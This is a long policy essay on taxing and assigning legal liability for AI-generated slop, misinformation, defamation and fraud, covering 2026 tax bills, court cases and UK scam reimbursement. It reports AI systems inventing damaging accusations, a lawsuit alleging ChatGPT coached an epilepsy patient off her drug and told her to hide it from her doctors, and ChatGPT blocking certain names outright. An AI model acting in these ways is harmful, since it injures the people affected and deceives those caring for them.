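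A tax payment transfers money from the payer to the government, so the social cost of the tax is the worthwhile activity it stops. If the man would pay up to 5 cents for help with his apology, and the help costs 1 cent to supply, a 5-cent tax makes him go without. Society loses 4 cents, and no reader spends less time on junk.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing in Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), would apply token taxes to AI services that people consume and exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things. This is standard advice for raising revenue, because taxes on business inputs discourage investment. It would be the wrong design for a tax on slop, because it would exempt the tokens a content farm uses and tax people who use AI for themselves.

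The company that sends money to the tax office may not bear the cost either. In a competitive market,

buyers' share of a tax = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

If the quantity AI companies supply responds three times as strongly to price as the quantity their customers buy, the customers pay three-quarters of the tax. Each response is measured as the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 per cent. Faivre and Cen point out that passing the tax on to customers can be what a corrective tax needs, since higher prices discourage the harmful use. This works only if the customers who pay more are the ones doing harm.

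Some producers would escape a token tax altogether. A farm can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no company counts its tokens. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, expects large firms to run models themselves or negotiate discounts, which would leave smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill in August 2026 to close the gap. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Casar's office, a company that deploys an open-weight model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so a content farm that never employed a writer might owe nothing.

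Others could leave the country. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy quotes analysts at the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute who warn that tougher American treatment of data centres would push them overseas. A content farm can move more easily than a data centre, since it needs only a laptop and a way to receive payments. Its readers are harder to move, and a tax on advertising can be based on where they are. Maryland's digital advertising tax, for example, applies to ads shown in the state, wherever the company that sells them is based.

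### Taxes on expression

Maryland passed its digital advertising tax in 2021, the first of its kind in the United States. Rates start at 2.5 per cent for companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue and rise to 10 per cent at $15 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax*). The threshold exempts almost every content farm. By July 2026 the state had collected about $535.5 million, according to the tax software company Avalara (2026), and had left it unspent while lawsuits over the tax continued.

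The caution was sensible. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock, and ordered refunds with interest for 2022. PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026) lists the grounds:

- The tax violates the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that forbids states from taxing online commerce more harshly than its offline equivalent.
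- It violates the Constitution's protections for trade between states and for due process.
- Its exemption for broadcasters and news media violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

In 2023 Maryland's Supreme Court set aside an earlier trial court ruling that had struck down the tax, because the companies should have gone through the state's tax procedures first, according to CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland's Digital Advertising Tax* (2026). In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a part of the law that kept companies from telling customers about the tax. Observers expected Maryland to appeal the August rulings, which don't bind other states. Utah, Washington and Illinois passed similar laws in the year before the rulings, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026), and Utah and Washington already face challenges.

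The First Amendment ruling creates the most difficulty for a tax on slop. An advertising tax hits newspapers harder than content farms, so a legislature would naturally exempt the news, but the court found that exemption unconstitutional. Exempting small companies would spare most newspapers, but also most content farms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects companies to challenge other states' taxes over global revenue thresholds too.

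The Supreme Court has long distrusted special taxes on publishing. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that, after an exemption, fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A tax on AI tokens would resemble the ink tax, but it might survive if it applied to every use of AI, because it would not single out publishers. In 1987 the court struck down an Arkansas sales tax that exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines but not general ones, because officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether it owed the tax.

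A tax on misinformation or "low-quality" content would require officials to make the same kind of judgement. In 2012 the court also refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Kazemi and Mihalcea argue that taxing platforms keeps the government out of regulating speech, since each platform would choose how to respond. But the tax owed would still depend on an official view of what is false, and the cheapest way for a platform to reduce it would be to delete anything doubtful, including true claims that fact-checkers haven't settled yet.

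These limits apply only in the United States. Britain has taxed the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces at 2 per cent since 2020, but the tax is meant to raise money from companies with British users and does not depend on what their pages contain.

### Levies that raise money

*AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by the tax economists Gordon and Patel, criticises lawmakers for arguing over which AI tax to adopt before asking what they wanted to achieve. The intended use of the revenue matters because a corrective tax raises less money if it changes behaviour, as Romer accepted. A levy meant to fund something needs steady revenue, so it depends on the taxed activity continuing.

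Pepi's slop tax is a levy based on a company's share value, so a company that stopped producing slop would owe the same amount unless its share price fell. One clause would give platforms a reason to act by also charging those that do nothing to keep slop off their sites. Pepi estimates that the levy would raise $200 billion a year for a public trust to fund artists, institutions and research. That is about 950 times the figure he gives for the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts funder. Landymore, in *An Elegant Solution to AI Slop*, presents the low rate as an advantage because companies would have less reason to fight it. The low rate also gives them little reason to change. One reader commented under Pepi's draft that AI companies would in effect be buying permission to carry on.

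Congress received several AI tax proposals in 2026. Leddy's round-up and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describe the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would tax | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, H.R. 10044 (August) | The value of tokens sold or AI revenue, whichever is higher, at a rate that rises with unemployment | Jobs in housing, infrastructure and care |
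| Sanders, S. 4825 (June) | AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million, which would pay 50 per cent in shares | A public wealth fund |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 (August) | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure |
| Wyden, draft (August) | Data centre operators' gross receipts | People whom AI harms economically |

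None of these targets slop or misinformation. If AI-made junk doubled while unemployment stayed the same, Casar's rate would not change. Salinas's tax comes closest to Pigou's rule, because electricity use is easy to measure and many of the costs to a data centre's neighbours rise with it. But a data centre's electricity use does not depend on whether it produces junk or medical research.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, companies and automation, but none specifically on slop or misinformation. States have mostly responded to slop by requiring disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. ALEC's model bill, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, would stop states from taxing AI products more heavily than equivalent software.

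A levy can still reduce harm if the government spends the money well. Faivre and Cen see funding oversight as a separate reason to tax AI, and compare it with the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation in the United States. The government would not need to know who caused which harm. It could, for example, pay people to read security reports for open-source projects such as curl, where volunteers now do the work. But unless the law reserves the money for such uses, legislators can spend it on anything. Faivre and Cen also note that the US Senate can pass tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other AI laws need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

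### Stamps and deposits

Bill Gates once suggested charging a penny or less for each email, which would barely affect ordinary users but would ruin someone who sends millions a day. According to the spam estimate, a million messages cost recipients about $420 in lost time, or 0.04 cents each, and earned spammers only about $6. Charging the Pigouvian rate of 0.04 cents per message would therefore wipe out nearly all spam, and a penny is about 24 times that rate. At a penny, a club that sends a weekly newsletter to 10,000 members would pay $5,200 a year for messages that its members asked for.

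An *attention bond* avoids this problem. The sender puts down a deposit, and the recipient keeps it if the message was unwelcome, so the sender expects to pay

expected charge = deposit × chance that the recipient keeps it

If senders must put down a $5 deposit that the recipient can keep when a message is unwelcome, someone who is 95 per cent sure their message will be welcome expects to pay 25 cents, while someone sending junk expects to pay nearly $5. Nobody has to define slop, because the recipient decides which messages are unwelcome, and the money compensates the person whose time the message took.

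The same idea could work for grant applications. With AI, applying for a $10,000 grant was worthwhile for anyone with more than a 0.025 per cent chance of winning. Suppose the funder asks for a $25 deposit, enough to cover the reviewer's hour, and keeps it if the application is hopeless. Someone who expects to lose the deposit if they don't win would then need a chance of about 0.275 per cent for applying to be worthwhile. The deposit discourages fewer people than ten hours of writing did, but it wastes much less of applicants' time. It could also put off good applicants who are short of money.

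Recipients may abuse the power to set a price on their attention. Anderson and de Palma find that when people can opt out of telemarketing, as Americans can by joining the national Do Not Call list, too many do, because they ignore the profit that callers lose. Even so, letting people opt out is better than banning the calls. Where senders must put down a deposit, recipients may also be tempted to keep the money even if they enjoyed the message.

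Rao and Reiley, who produced the spam estimate, warn that spammers would adapt to stamps and bonds by sending from hijacked accounts, leaving the owners to pay. A thief could also make a hijacked account write to addresses he controls and keep the deposits. Stolen accounts would then be worth more, so people would have more reason to steal them.

They prefer to cut off the spammers' payments. A shop that sells pills through spam needs a bank to process its customers' cards, and few banks were willing to. Finding another willing bank is slow and expensive, unlike getting a new email address, which takes seconds. Card companies and regulators can put pressure on those banks without judging the content of any message, and honest senders pay nothing.

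Advertisers have similarly cut payments to content farms without any tax, and companies in the American advertisers' benchmark now spend almost nothing on "made-for-advertising" sites. But cutting off payments works only on people who publish for money, not on propaganda operations such as Storm-1516.

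## Making someone legally liable

A court can make a company pay for harm after it has happened, so the government doesn't have to estimate in advance how much harm the average page or post will do. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells homeowners that a roofer was convicted of fraud, and he loses $80,000 because of it. If the developer has to pay him $80,000, it has the same reason to prevent the next false accusation as it would under a tax of that amount. The roofer also gathers the evidence, which a tax office would struggle to do. But this works only if he finds out about the accusation, sues, wins and collects the money.

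### How much care is enough

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Three years later Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner had been careless, and he put the question as algebra. A person is *negligent*, or legally careless, if they skip a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the loss if it happens.

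Suppose a chatbot makes 50 damaging false accusations a year, each costing its victim $100,000. (The figures are invented.) Checking everything it writes about named people would cost the developer $2 million a year and prevent 40 of the accusations. That would avoid $4 million of harm, so a developer that skips the check is negligent. A stricter check would cost another $3 million a year but prevent only five more accusations, or $500,000 of harm, so a careful developer can leave it out.

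Under a negligence rule, a developer that runs the first check owes nothing to the ten remaining victims. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm however careful it was, so it owes them $1 million. It runs the same checks under either rule, because paying $500,000 in damages is cheaper than a $3 million check. But strict liability may lead it to stop the chatbot from discussing named people at all. If that feature earns $600,000 a year after the cost of the check, the developer will keep it under negligence and drop it under strict liability. Dropping it is right if $600,000 is the whole benefit. If users also get $3 million of consumer surplus from the answers, strict liability ends a service that is worth more than the harm it does.

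### One victim in fifty

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when lawsuits control a risk better than rules that a government writes in advance. Lawsuits do well when

1. the people who create the risk know more about it than a regulator would;
2. they can pay for the harm they do;
3. their victims are likely to sue;
4. the legal process is cheap compared with the harm.

AI companies meet the first two conditions for most harms, because they know better than any official how often their models generate false claims, and they have the money to pay damages. Content farms and scammers don't meet the second, because a possible $100,000 judgment deters someone with $3,000 no more than a possible $3,000 one would.

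The likelihood of a lawsuit affects how much a court should award. If victims lose $10,000 each and only one in 50 sues and wins, a company that pays $10,000 in damages has done $500,000 of harm. To make it bear the full cost, the court would have to award

damages = loss ÷ chance of paying = $10,000 ÷ 0.02 = $500,000

This *damages multiplier* is hard to use in practice. A possible $500,000 award will attract more plaintiffs, and if five in 50 sue, the company pays $2.5 million for $500,000 of harm. American courts also limit awards that are many times the plaintiff's loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had been awarded $1 million in compensation for their loss, and said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional.

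The table sets out how a lawsuit might go for each harm.

| Harm | Who might be sued | One victim's loss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice or fake ad | Scammer, platform, bank | Often thousands of dollars | The scammer is abroad or has no money |
| False accusation by a chatbot | Developer, anyone who repeats it | Lost work or customers | Finding out, and proving carelessness |
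| Dangerous medical advice | Developer, human author, platform | Injury or death | Proving that the advice caused it |
| Loan advice with a secret commission | The chatbot's operator | $900 in the earlier example | The borrower may never notice |
| Fake review | Seller, reviewer, shopping site | About 24 cents | Nobody sues over 24 cents |
| Useless web page | Content farm, search engine | 15 seconds | Publishing a useless page breaks no law |
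| Fall in public trust | Everyone who posted a fake | No agreed measure | No individual victim |

The table leaves out advertisers because a brand whose ad appears beside a false story has usually done nothing unlawful. The exception is an advertiser that is itself running a scam.

### False accusations by chatbots

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. When a chatbot makes up the statement, the developer is the obvious defendant because no human wrote it.

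The first American case to reach a judgment was weak. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The journalist was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show that he was entitled to damages (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Economically this was the right result, since the accusation took up at most 90 minutes of a journalist's time and caused Walters no loss.

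The ruling on fault could matter more in later cases. According to law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent facts. The judge answered that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error however careful it had been. In Hand's terms, Walters had shown that P was above zero but had offered no evidence about B, the precautions a reasonable company would have taken. Goldman points out that OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard the court applied, so it will probably always meet that standard, while a smaller developer might not. He adds that if a warning label is enough to defeat a claim, suits of this kind have no future.

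Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case because it says it lost customers. Google's AI generated a false claim that the state attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River's lawyers put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the error, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search still produced the claim in November 2025. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court.

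Even if Wolf River proves its full loss, the social cost is smaller than $24.7 million. Customers who cancelled probably bought panels from someone else, so much of the loss is a transfer to rival installers. Damages equal to the whole loss would make Google pay more than the harm to society, but the excess would partly make up for victims who never sue.

Many people probably never learn that a chatbot has made false claims about them, because they rarely see the answers it gives to strangers. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts only nine AI libel suits in American courts by June 2026. The latest two concern a subtler error. A crypto entrepreneur had settled a case in which a court found that he had sold unregistered securities but did not find fraud. He says that answers from Google's and X's chatbots stated that the court had found fraud. Early results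 in AI libel suits favoured the developers, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026).

In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's Bard accused him of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents. She also left open Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. His evidence for this theory is weak because it came from the chatbot, and chatbots can make false statements about their own programming. The decision only lets the case continue, and Starbuck must still prove fault and loss.

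In May 2026 the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from linking two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they made connections that appeared in none of the pages they cited. It gave no weight to the label marking them as AI-generated, reasoning that casual readers don't check a summary that looks complete. Each breach of the order could cost Google up to €250,000. The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Earlier, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary but found that the summary in that case was not false in context.

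### Whose words are they?

In the United States, a company sued over online content usually defends itself with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability as the publisher of information that came from someone else. If a man posts on Facebook that his neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the man but not Facebook.

A chatbot's answer doesn't clearly come from someone else, because the law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as one of its authors, and the developer's model at least produced the wording. Some lawyers ask whether the chatbot could count as a separate speaker. Reason cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's objection that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Munich court made much the same argument under German law.

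*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two rulings that mark the boundary of Section 230 protection, both issued by the same federal judge in California on 24 March 2026. Both suits came from people who had lost money in "pump and dump" schemes, in which criminals buy cheap shares, push up the price with false advertising and sell. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text in the ads, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said only that Meta's software had shown the ads to more people, and the judge dismissed the case.

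The Bouck plaintiffs still lost. In June the judge held that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was about lies in the sale of securities, and a 1998 federal law bars such suits under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. The victims had a provable loss and a defendant able to pay, but they recovered nothing. They could still try a federal securities claim, but Goldman doubts it would succeed.

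If other courts follow the March rulings, liability for the same false sentence could depend on where it appears. Suppose a content farm publishes an AI-written story falsely claiming that a restaurant poisoned its customers. The farm is liable as the author. Facebook is protected when a user shares the link. A search engine is also protected if it only lists the page, but probably not if its AI summarizes the story and adds a death that the farm never mentioned. This gives companies a reason to quote their sources exactly, though an exact copy of a lie does as much damage as a paraphrase.

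Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny them that protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). Many suits over chatbots avoid Section 230 altogether, as Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains. When it does come up, courts have become more reluctant to apply it at the start of a case, according to two lawyers whose article Munger, Tolles & Olson summarises in *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

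### Proving that advice did the damage

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. If they are true, the case would have a record of what the victim read and what she did next, which most misinformation claims lack.

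Someone who refused a vaccine after months of scrolling has no such record. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With only statistics to go on, that means

(R − 1) ÷ R > 50%, so R > 2

where R is how many times as likely the harm is among people who saw the false claim. Suppose a rumour makes people 1.4 times as likely to refuse a vaccine. Then 40 of every 140 refusals among people who saw it are due to the rumour, which is 29 per cent. Each refuser has a 29 per cent chance of being one of the 40, so all 140 lose in court and whoever spread the rumour pays nothing. If R were 2.1, all of them could win, and the defendant would pay for almost twice the harm it did. Courts could instead award each plaintiff 29 per cent of the loss, which would come to the right total. A few have divided damages in this way where several firms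 sold the same harmful drug, but nobody has a reliable R for a rumour.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon make some of this easier. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products that go on the market after that date. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the harm if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data, but not reputational damage or money lost to a scam.

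It may not cover bad advice either, because the preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, coverage could depend on whether a court treats the answer as information or as a software malfunction.

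In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue for negligence, including over harms that the product rules exclude. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. A company defamed by an AI system's output in Europe therefore still depends on national law, as the Munich publishers did.

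### Losses too small to sue over

A shopper who loses 24 cents to a fake review will not hire a lawyer. A class action doesn't help much, because the combined losses are also small. The simulated loss to Amazon shoppers was $1.08 million across a sample with about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews, or roughly $700 per product, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit. Honest sellers are better plaintiffs because they lost $4.3 million in total, and American law lets a business sue a competitor for false advertising. Most of that loss is a transfer rather than a social cost, but a rival who sues to recover it also protects shoppers.

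Regulators can act even when no victim does. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to create, buy or sell them, including those written by AI. A seller that knew or should have known that its reviews were fake faces a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate. The manipulators in the Amazon sample gained about $2,500 per product, so one penalty of that size would wipe out the expected profit if the chance of paying it were above one in 21. The agency has been slow to use the rule. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies.

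The American rule largely exempts sites that only host reviews, even though they are the companies best able to spot patterns of fakes. Since April 2025, Britain has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes, and its competition regulator can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Makers of AI tools have also avoided liability in the United States. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, a writing service whose customers had generated fake reviews in bulk, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

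States can sue on behalf of scattered victims too. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT and failed to protect children, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). An attorney general can sue without each family finding a lawyer, but must show that the company broke a law. No law requires an article about washing machines to be useful. If a legislature created such a duty, forty readers could claim about 7 cents each, and amateurs who explain something badly could also be sued.

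Lost trust is even harder for a court to handle. A photographer is harmed when nobody believes her genuine flood pictures, but thousands of people who had never heard of her posted the fakes that caused the disbelief.

### Making the banks repay

The law can also put the cost on someone other than the wrongdoer. In 1970 the lawyer and economist Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should look for the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Britain has tried this with *authorised push payment* fraud, in which a scammer persuades someone to send the money themselves. Banks had long refunded payments that customers had not authorised, but those tricked into paying had no general right to a refund.

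Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to repay most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams up to £85,000 per claim (Frontier Economics, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, technical report, 2026). The victim's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost, so each has a reason to look for scammers among its customers. Firms can refuse a customer who was grossly careless. In the first 18 months, they rejected only 3 per cent of claims on such grounds and repaid 88 per cent of the money lost in scams covered by the rule (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

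The regulator commissioned an independent evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which found that the rule had cut losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The Payment Systems Regulator's own summary, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, also reports nearly 35,000 fewer scams. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* puts the extra cost to payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year.

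On these figures, the rule's benefits exceed its costs by £17 million to £29 million a year, but this counts stolen money as a loss. If stolen money is treated as a transfer instead, the rule breaks even only if the other savings, such as victims' time and distress, are worth at least the £1,260 to £1,600 that firms spend to prevent each scam. That is plausible for people who lose their savings, but less so for someone tricked out of £50.

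People might also have become careless once they knew the bank would pay. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that there was no evidence of significant carelessness, or of firms leaving the market. One reason may be that few people know about the rule. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), over a third of victims said they got nothing back, and around half of those had never asked. So at least one victim in six doesn't claim, even though claiming is free and doesn't require finding the thief. Full deterrence would need a multiplier of about 1.2, compared with 50 in the earlier example.

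The banks' trade body, UK Finance, disputes this positive result. It argues that the evaluation misses scams that take months to come to light, such as romance fraud, where a victim makes an average of 9.7 payments before realising. UK Finance's own figures show losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22 per cent on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Both could be right, because the evaluation compares losses with an estimate of what they would have been without the rule, while UK Finance compares one year with the next and counts more types of payment. But the 21 per cent figure covers only the early period, and the renewed rise in total losses makes a lasting fall less convincing. Scammers may have moved to payments outside the rule, a shift that Frontier Economics allows for.

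Banks may also be the wrong firms to hold liable, or at least not the only ones. According to UK Finance (2026), 66 per cent of cases in 2025 began online and another 17 per cent by phone or text. A platform that removes one fake investment advertisement can prevent dozens of thefts, each of which a bank would otherwise have to spot among millions of honest payments. Yet the platform owes the victims nothing under the British rule. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls on the communications regulator, Ofcom, to hold social media companies accountable. The argument is sound, although the banks would save money if Ofcom did so. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 that platforms should reimburse banks for fraud that began with content the platforms had been told about and left up.

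This approach works for payment fraud because the loss is a sum on a bank statement and both banks are easy to identify. It would be much harder to apply to a vaccine rumour, where no statement records the loss and there is no transaction for a bank to handle.

### What liability discourages

Making platforms liable for harmful posts can lead them to delete useful ones, because they pay for the harm but get little of the benefit. Suppose a customer correctly warns people online that a local builder does dangerous work, and the warning saves its readers $2,000. The platform earns 50 cents from showing it. The builder threatens to sue, and the platform thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a case that would cost $50,000 to defend, even if it wins. Keeping the post up has an expected cost of $5, which is more than the platform earns from it, so the platform deletes it.

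The cost of winning a lawsuit is therefore central to the argument over Section 230. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main value was in ending bad cases before they became expensive. Large companies can absorb the legal bills, but a small forum may prefer to close its comments. Fuller's *Defamation by AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI developers, since negligence disputes often require expensive evidence-gathering. It also warns that people who repeat a chatbot's false claims may be sued next.

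The multiplier makes this worse because it raises a platform's potential losses over true posts as well as false ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* concedes that allowing any claims over AI output will lead to many more, both sound and unsound.

AI developers can also avoid legal risk by limiting what their models write. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted over bribery that he had in fact reported. Blocking his name prevents the false claim, but it also hides his whistleblowing and affects everyone else called Brian Hood.

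One compromise is to make companies liable only for what they leave up after a complaint. Companies then don't have to check everything in advance, and a victim like Wolf River can still recover damages for the months after it complained. The Munich publishers had complained to Google twice, and a search eight days after the first complaint still produced much the same accusations. But complaints are easy to send, and a platform that has to pay if it ignores a valid one will also remove content over some invalid ones. PPC Land reports that German businesses already use the EU's complaint procedures systematically to have critical reviews removed. If this removes honest bad reviews, it affects shoppers in much the same way as buying fake good ones.
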